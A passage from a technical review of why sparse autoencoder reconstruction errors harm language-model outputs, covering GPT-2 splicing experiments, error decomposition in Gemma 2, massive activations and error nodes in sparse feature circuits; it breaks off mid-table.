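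The last two rows show that the damage must come from the direction of the error, not from lost length. Reconstructions tend to be too short, but shortening the original activation by the same amount hardly changed the output, and restoring the reconstruction's length didn't help. Length matters little because GPT-2 normalizes the activation before each sublayer, which undoes most of a uniform rescaling.

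Another possibility was that errors compound across positions. An SAE might make similar errors on neighboring tokens, whereas the random vectors were independent of each other. So Gurnee also replaced the activation only at token 32 and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens, averaging over 16,000 texts. Every replacement now had a smaller effect, but the reconstruction's KL divergence was still more than twice that of the random vector, both at token 32 and at the token after it. (The one exception was the following token at layer 11.)

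The effect varies widely between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the effect of the reconstruction with the effects of 500 random vectors per token. Some reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random vector, while many were far worse. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, so the SAEs seem to represent some tokens consistently badly. It isn't clear which tokens these are. Gurnee found no correlation between the gap and how common a token is. The tokens with the largest average gaps look rare, but averages over a handful of occurrences are noisy, so rare tokens turn up at both extremes.

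For SAEs on the output of the attention sublayers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee expected a smaller ratio there because one sublayer's output is a small part of the residual stream.

### Are random directions a fair comparison?

Gurnee's post contains the most important objection to its own result. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions but mostly stay within 500 of them, and the model ignores the rest. A random vector then has about half of its squared length in directions that have no effect. An SAE's error probably has less there, because it is the difference between a real activation and an approximation of it.

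A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't go below zero, so for a small displacement $\delta$ it has no linear term:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F\, \delta,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. For random displacements of length $\epsilon$ in $n$ dimensions, the average is $\epsilon^2\, \text{tr}(F)/2n$. Now suppose that the output is equally sensitive to $k$ perpendicular directions and ignores the others, and that the SAE's error lies entirely within those $k$. The error's KL divergence is then $n/k$ times the random average. With GPT-2's 768 dimensions, ratios between 2.2 and 4.5 would follow if roughly 170 to 350 directions mattered. Real sensitivities aren't all-or-nothing like this, and the SAE's error may be too large for the approximation, but the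 example shows that Gurnee's ratios don't require anything unusual about SAEs.

A commenter on Gurnee's post interpreted the result as mild evidence in favor of SAEs. The commenter argued that later layers respond to the activation's components along many specific directions and filter out very small components as noise. A random vector would change every component slightly, so its effects would be filtered out, while an error aligned with the model's real features would change a few components enough to affect later layers. Gurnee liked the argument but pointed out that, if it were right, reconstructions would always be among the most harmful displacements and random ones would vary little, which is a more uniform pattern than the data showed.

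Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced the baseline. They drew two vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used their difference as the direction:

$$x' = x + \lVert e \rVert\, \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}.$$

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the expected KL divergence for a small displacement becomes roughly $\epsilon^2\, \text{tr}(F\Sigma)/(2\,\text{tr}(\Sigma))$. This now gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more, and none to directions in which they do not vary. As a check, the two researchers also used differences between pairs of real activations and got very similar results.

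With the old baseline, Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's finding. With either new baseline, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to the reconstruction's, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. They concluded that SAE errors are not abnormally harmful. However, the match was better at some layers than at others. In the forum version of their paper, they list this as an open question and say the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves could be responsible. The evidence also comes from a single small, old model.

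I would not take much comfort from the new baseline, though the correction itself looks right.

Using a random but realistic displacement of the same length as the baseline raises the figure for comparison, but it doesn't change how much the reconstruction affects the output. An error that does as much damage as this baseline is still a poor result for a trained system. Ideally, an SAE's unavoidable error would lie in the directions to which the model is least sensitive, so that it did less damage than a random displacement, but training on squared error does not encourage this. Engels and colleagues likewise found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both add to the loss, roughly in proportion to their size.

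### Activation plateaus

The new baseline also changed the interpretation of some evidence that models tolerate small displacements of any kind. If they did, small reconstruction errors would be harmless. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took ten-token texts and gradually moved the last token's activation at an early layer of GPT-2 small. The output barely changed at first and then changed sharply. In one test that kept the activation's length constant, the KL divergence hardly changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees.

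They called the flat region an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from a random vector with realistic mean and covariance instead of a real activation. They proposed that the plateau comes from error correction: a network that stores features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them, so it should also suppress other small disturbances.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the plateau was shorter when they moved towards another real activation than when they moved towards a random vector, which suggested that real feature directions have a special effect. Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation $x$ to a target $t$ is $t - x$, so moving along it also removes part of $x$, which has a large effect by itself. When they used differences between two other activations, which don't involve $x$, real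 and random directions had almost the same effect. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in this part of the results. Heimersheim didn't withdraw the finding that plateaus exist, which came from comparing starting points rather than directions.

However, KL divergence exaggerates the plateaus. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a similar step-shaped curve when they moved the activation at the end of the model, where no later layer could correct the change. Part of the flat start is expected, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small displacement. They therefore measured the distance between final-layer activations instead. These curves rose gently from the start, but the ones around real activations were still the flattest.

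Their main experiment built artificial activations out of SAE latents. The plateaus around these were weaker than around real activations, even when they matched how often the latents fire and the angles between them. Reconstruction error contributed little to this difference, so the cause was probably the particular combinations of latents. This could matter for strong edits, which also produce combinations that the model never generates. A model may tolerate an error of a given size around a normal activation but not around a heavily edited one.

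### Benchmark scores

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations*, Anders and Bloom (2024) measured whether a model still gets answers right when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. They used the same GPT-2 small SAEs as Gurnee and replaced activations one layer at a time.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the original model answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. Splicing early layers reduced accuracy only slightly, while splicing late layers reduced it appreciably. The pattern was reversed on the Children's Book Test, in which the model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing noun in the next one. The original model scored 41.9%. Accuracy fell to about zero with an early layer spliced and to about two thirds of the original with a late layer spliced.

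The length of the prompts probably explains the reversal. The SAEs were trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and the Children's Book Test prompts are longer. On ordinary web text, Anders and Bloom found that reconstruction error and the number of active latents rose steeply after position 128, most of all in the early layers. An SAE can perform well on average and still fail completely on a type of input it never saw in training.

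Average loss also poorly predicted how the splice affected individual answers. On LAMBADA, the rise in loss over a prompt had about the same distribution whether the splice made a correct answer wrong, left it correct, or made a wrong answer correct. In some prompts, the probability of the correct word fell, but the probabilities of competing words fell further, so the spliced model got the answer right.

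*Line of Sight* (2025) tested reconstructions in a model that takes images as well as text. Splicing them in at the image tokens only slightly reduced accuracy on visual question answering. Splicing them in at all tokens reduced accuracy to near chance, and the model no longer gave coherent responses. The likely cause, according to the paper, is again a mismatch with the training data, which consisted mainly of image captions with simple instructions, while the benchmark asked more complex multiple-choice questions. The same SAEs were fairly competitive with SAEs for text-only models on loss recovered.

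If the unedited splice already reduces a model to guessing, it also fails as a control, because comparing it with a spliced edit can't show what the edit would do to the working model. It is worth running the unedited splice on an experiment's actual prompts before relying on any spliced result.

### Splicing several layers

One might expect the damage to add up when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers. For SAEs on the residual stream, it doesn't work that way. A splice at every token position replaces everything that later layers read. If each SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run, only the last splice affects the output, because it overwrites whatever the earlier ones did. If the SAEs instead run in sequence on the modified activations, an earlier splice can affect the output only by changing what the next SAE receives. (SAEs on sublayer outputs are different,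 since their errors do add up in the residual stream.)

The change in input is a problem for later SAEs, though. Anders and Bloom replaced the activations at one early layer of GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, then ran the later SAEs on the resulting activations. The later SAEs usually had larger errors and used more latents than on clean activations. The layer 9 SAE did worse whichever earlier layer they had replaced, and the layer 3 SAE did particularly badly after a replacement at layer 2.

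*ReSAE* measured the rise in loss from splicing reconstructions into Pythia-1.4B at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 at once, and compared it with the sum of the rises from splicing each layer alone. For ordinary SAEs, the joint rise was well below the sum, especially when few latents were active. That fits the overwriting argument, but it also means that adding up single-layer rises does not predict the rise from a multi-layer splice.

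The SAEs proposed in *ReSAE*, which encode only what a linear map can't predict from the previous selected layer, came much closer to adding up once at least 80 latents were active. Their results are further evidence that explained variance is a poor guide to the effect on the output. They explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (78–86% against 82–90%), yet they preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received clean activations. With 320 active latents, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model. When the SAEs ran in sequence, those from *ReSAE* did better with 160 or 320 active latents, but ordinary SAEs did better when very few were active.

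### Training an SAE to preserve the output

In 2024, Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the language model's output unchanged when a reconstruction replaces its activation. During training, the SAE's reconstruction is inserted into the model, and the loss is the KL divergence between the predictions made with and without it, as *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes. Because the model may still reach the same predictions through different internal computations, a variant also penalizes differences between the activations at later layers.

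Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that end-to-end training takes about four times the usual compute, since every step runs the language model with and without the reconstruction spliced in and then passes gradients back through the model. End-to-end training also rules out some standard ways of saving compute, such as collecting activations once and reusing them for several SAEs.

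Karvonen's cheaper alternative is to train on squared error as usual and switch to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\right).$$

For every batch, $\alpha$ is set to the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence, so the two terms count equally. Their total stays at the scale of the original squared error, so any sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight. This short finetune removed 20–50% of the rise in loss caused by splicing in the reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20.

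*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the SAE unchanged and instead adapts the language model to it with a small low-rank update to the model's weights. The drawback is that any later experiment is on a slightly different model. Karvonen found that adapting the model, finetuning the SAE and adding a small correction after the SAE gave similar gains, and that combining them added very little. Even a rank-2 update to the SAE captured more than half of the benefit. Training on squared error evidently leaves one fairly simple mistake that any of these methods can fix. But at least half of the rise in loss remains after finetuning.

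Making the error less harmful directly helps only spliced edits, which drop the error. Error-preserving edits and additive steering keep it, so they benefit only if the new training also produces better decoder vectors or, where the edit uses them, better activation strengths.

Karvonen tested finetuned SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of evaluations for SAEs, and the results were mixed. For SAEs with a ReLU encoder, scores improved on RAVEL, which checks whether an edit can change one attribute, such as a city's location, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. Scores fell on a test that ablates latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier.

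Lee and Heimersheim added decoder vectors to GPT-2 activations, choosing latents that weren't active in the text. Vectors from the purely end-to-end SAE changed the output less than those from an ordinary SAE with a similar L0. Vectors from the variant that also matches later activations had effects closer to the ordinary SAE's, particularly for long displacements. They note that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents. A weaker effect per unit of length isn't necessarily a defect, since one can add a larger multiple of the vector, but these results give no sign that training on the output finds more powerful steering directions.

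The end-to-end SAEs' errors also behaved unusually when Lee and Heimersheim extended the error vector to greater lengths. The KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. In the forum version, they suspect that the end-to-end SAE keeps the KL divergence low by using parts of the space that activations don't normally occupy. Editing such a reconstruction might then push the activation into the region where the KL divergence rises sharply, even though splicing it in unedited looked harmless.

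End-to-end SAEs also tend to have a larger squared error, because much of what they leave out has little effect on next-token prediction in ordinary text. An error-preserving edit passes this error to the later layers unchanged, so more of the activation can't be changed by editing the latents.

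## What does the unreconstructed part of an activation contain?

The damage from a splice depends on the direction of the reconstruction error, and therefore on what the SAE leaves out. The error might contain features that a larger dictionary would learn, structure that no sparse dictionary represents well, or mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. Engels and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by measuring how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation.

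### Splitting the error with a linear map

The method starts from a collection of activations $x$ and the errors $e$ that an SAE makes on them. Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens unusually well. On 150,000 of the remaining activations, they fitted the matrix $B$ and vector $c$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Bx + c - e \rVert^2 .$$

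The linear error is the prediction $Bx + c$, and the nonlinear error is the rest of $e$. They then measured $R^2$, the share of variance a prediction explains, on 97,000 other activations.

For the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. Shrinkage can't account for the result. If the map only restored missing length, its predictions would have a cosine similarity near 1 with $x$, but the similarity was about 0.5.

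Each of these percentages is an average of the $R^2$ scores of the individual coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that this average can differ from the share of the total variance explained. For example, if one coordinate has a variance of 100 and an $R^2$ of 0.9, and another has a variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.1, the average is 0.5, although the map explains 89% of the total variance.

### Which tokens have large errors

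The length of the error is easier to predict than its direction. A separate regression from the activation to the squared length of the error explained 70–95% of the variance for SAEs on both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with lower scores in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss on the token, did much worse. The token's identity was also a worse predictor than the activation, except in the first few layers.

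Larger SAEs also reconstruct poorly on much the same tokens as smaller ones. For pairs of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so for pairs further apart in size.

Unfamiliar text probably accounts for some of the difficult tokens. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data need more latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. An edit meant for unusual prompts may therefore involve a larger error than the SAE's published average.

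### What a wider dictionary removes

Engels and colleagues measured the nonlinear error on the same scale as FVU by adding the linear error to the reconstruction and calculating how much of the activation's variance was still unexplained. In the middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, this nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across SAE widths at a fixed L0, so widening the SAE reduced only the linear error. The same was true on individual tokens. At other layers, the nonlinear error also shrank somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

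For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote the fitted curve for total error as

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. It gives about 0.31 for 16,000 latents and 0.22 for a million. The limit of 0.186 is above the nonlinear FVU, so if both trends continued, even an extremely wide SAE would leave some linear error. Shi and colleagues caution that the limit is an extrapolation beyond the measured widths, and that it doesn't prove that every method must leave this much error.

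### Do the linear and nonlinear errors differ?

Engels and colleagues ran several tests of whether the split is meaningful. They trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The error came from a 16,000-latent SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which they chose because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. They scored interpretability by having Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation for each of 1,000 latents per SAE, then predict from the explanation alone where the latent would be active.

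| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its squared length from the activation | more accurate | clearly less accurate |
| FVU of a new SAE trained on it | about 0.54 | about 0.59 |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's latents | about 5 percentage points higher | lower |
| Loss recovered by adding it to the reconstruction | in proportion to its size, perhaps slightly more | in proportion to its size |

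The length test relies on a property of sparse features. Suppose that a vector $v$ is a sum of perpendicular directions $y_i$ of length one, and that each is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the directions present, which is the same as

$$\lVert v \rVert^2 = \Big(\sum_i s_i y_i\Big) \cdot v .$$

If a vector is a sum of features whose directions are orthogonal and whose strengths are fixed, its squared length is a linear function of the vector. This holds only approximately when the directions overlap slightly and the strengths vary. A linear function predicted the squared length of the activations themselves almost perfectly, and it was more accurate for the linear error than for the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that an SAE has yet to learn than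 the linear error does.

The differences are modest. Neither new SAE reconstructed its target well, but the one trained on the nonlinear error still explained about 41% of the variance, so the nonlinear error isn't pure noise. It also affects the loss, so dropping it isn't harmless.

### What the split can and can't show

Engels and colleagues propose that the error is a sum of three terms: features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and errors the SAE introduces when it reconstructs features it has learned. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces.

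They checked this on artificial data by treating SAE reconstructions as if they were activations, so every feature was known. They hid some of the latents to simulate unlearned features, added noise to the input to simulate dense structure, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced errors. The method's estimate of the dense component correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and its estimate of the introduced error correlated with the output noise at 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random vectors. Even without noise, it found a nonlinear part, which was largest when the simulated SAE had captured an intermediate number of the vectors.

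A short derivation shows why this can happen. Write $P$ for the best linear prediction from $x$. Because $x$ predicts itself perfectly, $P(e) = x - P(\hat{x})$, and the nonlinear error is

$$e - P(e) = P(\hat{x}) - \hat{x}.$$

The nonlinear error is therefore the negative of the part of the reconstruction that isn't a linear function of the activation. This also makes it less surprising that the team could predict about 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error from the reconstruction.

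An SAE can have a nonlinear error without making any mistakes on the features it has learned. Suppose that it reconstructs some features perfectly and misses the others, which account for a share $p$ of the variance. Suppose also that the captured and missed features are uncorrelated and spread over the activation space in the same way. The best linear guess at the missed part is then $p\,x$, which explains a share $p$ of the error's variance. The nonlinear FVU is

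$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = p(1 - p),$$

which is zero when the SAE captures everything or nothing and largest in between, as with the random vectors.

This formula gives nonlinear parts of 0.21 and 0.17 at the fitted curve's total FVUs of 0.31 and 0.22, while the linear part halves from about 0.10 to 0.05. So a linear error that shrinks while the nonlinear error stays fairly stable is weak evidence that SAEs introduce errors of their own. The example doesn't fully match the real data, because it predicts that linear error makes up 31% of the total at 16,000 latents, and the measured linear error was about half the total. The missed content therefore seems to lie partly in directions of its own, which agrees with the team's interpretation that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

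### Directions not yet learned

The evidence that the error contains unlearned directions is fairly strong, because wider SAEs capture some of what narrower ones miss. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues took latents from a larger SAE whose decoder vectors were unlike any in a smaller SAE. Adding all of these latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by about 10%.

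Rare features are especially likely to be missing. Shi and colleagues also summarise a test by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data in which some features were much more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them for the most common features.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their 34-million-latent SAE. O'Neill and colleagues argue that general training text leads an SAE to use its latents for common patterns, so they trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical text. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. A linear map also predicted less of their error, which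 O'Neill and colleagues take to mean that the SAEs had captured most of the linear structure in the domain.

The smaller total error supports their argument about unlearned features better than the drop in predictability does. In the example above, the predictable share of the error equals $p$, so a smaller error is automatically less predictable. The training text was also mostly exam questions in a uniform format, which may be easier to reconstruct than medical text in general.

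If an SAE hasn't learned a direction, it has no latent to clamp for it, so an edit that preserves the reconstruction error leaves that direction in the activation. The direction can matter even if it carries little variance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split a concept's vector into a component built from a few directions with a strong influence on the model's output words, and a remainder. The component held a median of 6–7% of the variance. Replacing it with another concept's component put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped instead. This doesn't show that SAEs miss such components.

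### Dense and curved structure

Dense structure can consist of many contributions that are each too faint to be worth activating a latent, so the sparsity penalty leaves them in the error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) sets up a simple model of such structure:

$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is one stable direction, and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over many other directions, all perpendicular to each other. Suppose $b$ is 10 and there are 1,000 of these other directions. The variation then has an average squared length of 100, and each direction contributes only about 0.1 on average. If every active latent adds 1 to the loss, activating a latent lowers the loss only when its direction contributes more than 1, which happens for fewer than 1 in 500 directions. Almost all of $g$ therefore ends up in the error. It would count as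 linear error, because it is nearly the projection of $x$ onto those 1,000 directions.

OpenAI's experiments with Gaussian noise suggest that unstructured activity of this kind would be very hard for SAEs to learn. Shi and colleagues reported that squared error scaled as width to the power −0.26 on GPT-2 small activations, but only as width to the power −0.04 on Gaussian data of the same dimension. At those rates, a dictionary ten times wider would remove about 45% of the width-dependent error on real activations and about 9% on noise. Neither figure measures how much dense structure real activations contain, and nobody has isolated that component in a trained model.

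The dictionary captures some dense structure. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma Scope SAEs represent real features. The dense structure that stays in the error is a problem for interventions because it is present on so many tokens. Splicing removes it from every token, and editing latents can't change it.

An SAE can represent a curved feature with many latents, each covering a short stretch of the curve. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE designs. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for particular final digits of years and others for particular decades. Describing a curve took far more latents than the number of dimensions in the space containing it. When the number of active latents is limited, part of the curve can be left in the error,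 but curvature alone doesn't prove that a wider SAE would always leave a remainder. Editing one of the year latents changes only part of the model's representation of years.

### Mistakes made by the encoder

To find out how much of the error comes from the encoder, Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries and replaced the encoder with an iterative search called gradient pursuit. With the same number of active latents as the original encoder, gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. They suspect that it mainly corrects easy errors such as shrinkage.

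Their results suggest that a better encoder for the same dictionary wouldn't remove much of the error. They also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the sublayer outputs at layer 19. These reconstructions predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so information from elsewhere in the model explains only a little of it.

Encoder mistakes can still distort individual edits. Suppose an activation contains nothing along a decoder vector $d$, but the encoder wrongly gives the latent a strength of 2. The reconstruction then contains $2d$, which the error cancels with $-2d$. If someone ablates the latent and keeps the error, the edited activation contains $-2d$, even though the concept wasn't there to remove. Adding a fixed multiple of $d$ would avoid this problem, because that edit doesn't depend on the latent's value.

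### Massive activations

The massive activations described earlier can distort an SAE's dictionary as well as its reported error. Early MLP sublayers produce these activations, which cause later attention to concentrate on the tokens where they occur. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

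A TopK SAE can reconstruct this dominant direction from one latent that points along it, or from several latents that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Both reconstructions have the same loss, so the choice depends on the random initialization. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the loss had no match in a second SAE trained with a different seed. Adding a penalty on activation strengths to TopK training raised the share of the top 50 with a match to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error.

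Latents that cancel each other are poor targets for intervention. Ablating one leaves the others' contributions uncancelled, which shifts the activation vector in directions unrelated to the massive activation. The paper tested this by removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average rise in loss from ablating the whole latent.

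The choice of latents also affected an editing task meant to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five latents from another sentence. With latents chosen from the original top 50, the edits never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When the ranking excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, the edits succeeded 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

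Massive activations also use up an SAE's limited number of active latents. On the affected tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, leaving almost none for other content. Removing that direction before running the SAE reduced the error in the remaining directions by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Most of that error therefore has another cause.

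Massive activations don't appear to explain the findings on linear and nonlinear error either. Those findings came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where FVU outside the dominant direction is only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU in the median SAE. For Gemma Scope 2, the ratio is about 2.1, so an SAE with a total FVU of 0.14 would typically leave about 29% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For Qwen-Scope, the ratio is about 99 on unfiltered activations, but its developers excluded extreme activations during training. At the early and middle layers tested, removing about 0.8% of activations lowers the ratio to roughly 1.03.

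## Does the model use the unreconstructed part to produce its behaviour?

Dropping the error makes a model's predictions worse, but that doesn't show that the model was using anything in it, because later layers might just work badly on unfamiliar activations. To find out, researchers have measured how the error affects one narrow behaviour at a time.

### The error as a node in a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that can produce some behavior largely on its own. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) search for circuits made of SAE latents. They run SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs of every layer, and treat each latent at each token position as a node in a graph of the model's computation. The latents don't add up to the full activation, so the graph also needs an error node for each SAE at each position. Each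 error node stands for a whole vector, with 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, and has no label.

To measure the effect of a node, Marks and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first prompt (the clean one), give a single node the value it has on the second prompt, and record the change in $m$. This is patching, and the change in $m$ is the node's indirect effect. For an error node, patching turns the clean activation into

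$$\hat{x}_{\text{clean}} + e_{\text{patch}} = x_{\text{clean}} + (e_{\text{patch}} - e_{\text{clean}}).$$

The latents at that layer keep their clean values. The parts that the two errors share cancel out, so patching captures only the part of the error that changes with the subject's number (singular or plural).

Patching every node separately would take too many runs, so they use the first-order approximation from earlier, which gives $g \cdot (e_{\text{patch}} - e_{\text{clean}})$ for an error node. This method, called attribution patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. It underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they average the gradient over ten points on the line between the clean and patched values. The nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold form the circuit.

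### Scoring a circuit by its faithfulness

A circuit should reproduce the behavior when everything else stops carrying information about the prompt. Marks and colleagues therefore set every node outside the circuit $C$ to its average value over the dataset and compute the faithfulness

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average metric with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the average for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with every node ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75.

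Leaving an error node out of the circuit is almost the same as splicing. The activation becomes $\hat{x} + \bar{e}$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average error on the task's prompts, whereas a plain splice leaves only $\hat{x}$. This difference can affect the faithfulness score. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a component with the same nonzero value on every prompt in the task. Setting it to zero is likely to give a very bad score, while replacing it with its value on another prompt gives a very good one.

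### What happens without the error nodes

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used four kinds of sentence, from simple openings like "The parents" to sentences where another noun comes between the subject and its verb. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. Circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of the performance.

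That comparison favours the SAEs, because one error node can carry far more information than one neuron can. The team therefore scored the circuits again without their error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the MLP and attention outputs did limited damage. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach.

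This matches Gemma Scope, where splicing in residual-stream SAEs raises the loss more than splicing in sublayer SAEs. When all residual-stream errors are replaced by their averages, information about the subject has to pass through each SAE in turn, and one SAE that fails to reconstruct it can block it.

The number of SAEs therefore matters when comparing faithfulness scores. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports a circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 latents. The paper places SAEs only at intervals along the residual stream, so information passes through fewer reconstructions than in the circuits of Marks and colleagues.

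The 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that the SAE errors in Pythia made up only 1–15% of the variance of the activations. It also reports that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggests that this share could measure SAE quality.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the model could perform the task without the circuit. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error left in place. The errors evidently can't produce agreement without those latents, although they could still help to compute them.

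These scores cover only the last two thirds of each model. Early components tend to respond to particular words, and the words in the test prompts differed from those in the prompts used to find the circuits.

### Subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied one of these circuits further in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a project for the research program AI Safety Camp. They describe their results as preliminary and partial. The task was agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls", not "assistants". In Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, they confirmed that residual-stream errors matter much more than other SAE errors.

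Their replication exposed a problem with averaging faithfulness over individual prompts. On many prompts the model scores the correct verb only slightly above the incorrect one, so $m(M)$ is close to $m(\varnothing)$ and the denominator of the faithfulness is close to zero. With $m(M) = 0.6$, $m(\varnothing) = 0.5$ and $m(C) = 1.5$, for example, the faithfulness is 10. The team therefore kept only prompts with $m(M) > 4$, which left 16,433 of 50,538. The average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

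The filter doesn't necessarily undermine the original paper's scores. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio of averages, so a few prompts with tiny denominators can't distort it in the same way. Kutsyk and colleagues also selected nodes with plain attribution patching, and they make no claim about the earlier results. All their later experiments use the filtered prompts, so their findings apply to sentences where the model is confident.

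### The cross-layer explanation

In the original circuit diagram, the error nodes' scores at the last word of the clause peak at layer 17 and fall sharply after layer 18. The layer 17 error node feeds strongly into a layer 18 latent for "plural subject", the most important latent up to that point. Based on this pattern, Kutsyk and colleagues guessed that the earlier errors contain partial results from computing that latent.

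Cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic, could explain why the SAEs miss those stages. A model may compute a feature across several layers, each adding one piece to the residual stream. An SAE trained on an intermediate layer would receive only a partial result, which may not correspond to any nameable property of the text. That SAE might leave the partial result in its error, while an SAE at a later layer could represent the finished feature with a latent.

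The team tested this guess by removing the errors and then restoring the latents that the errors supposedly help to compute. At the last token, they mean-ablated the residual-stream errors of every layer except the final two, 24 and 25. They then reset the latents with the highest attribution scores to their values in the unablated model.

| Latents restored at the last token | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
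| None | 0.13 |
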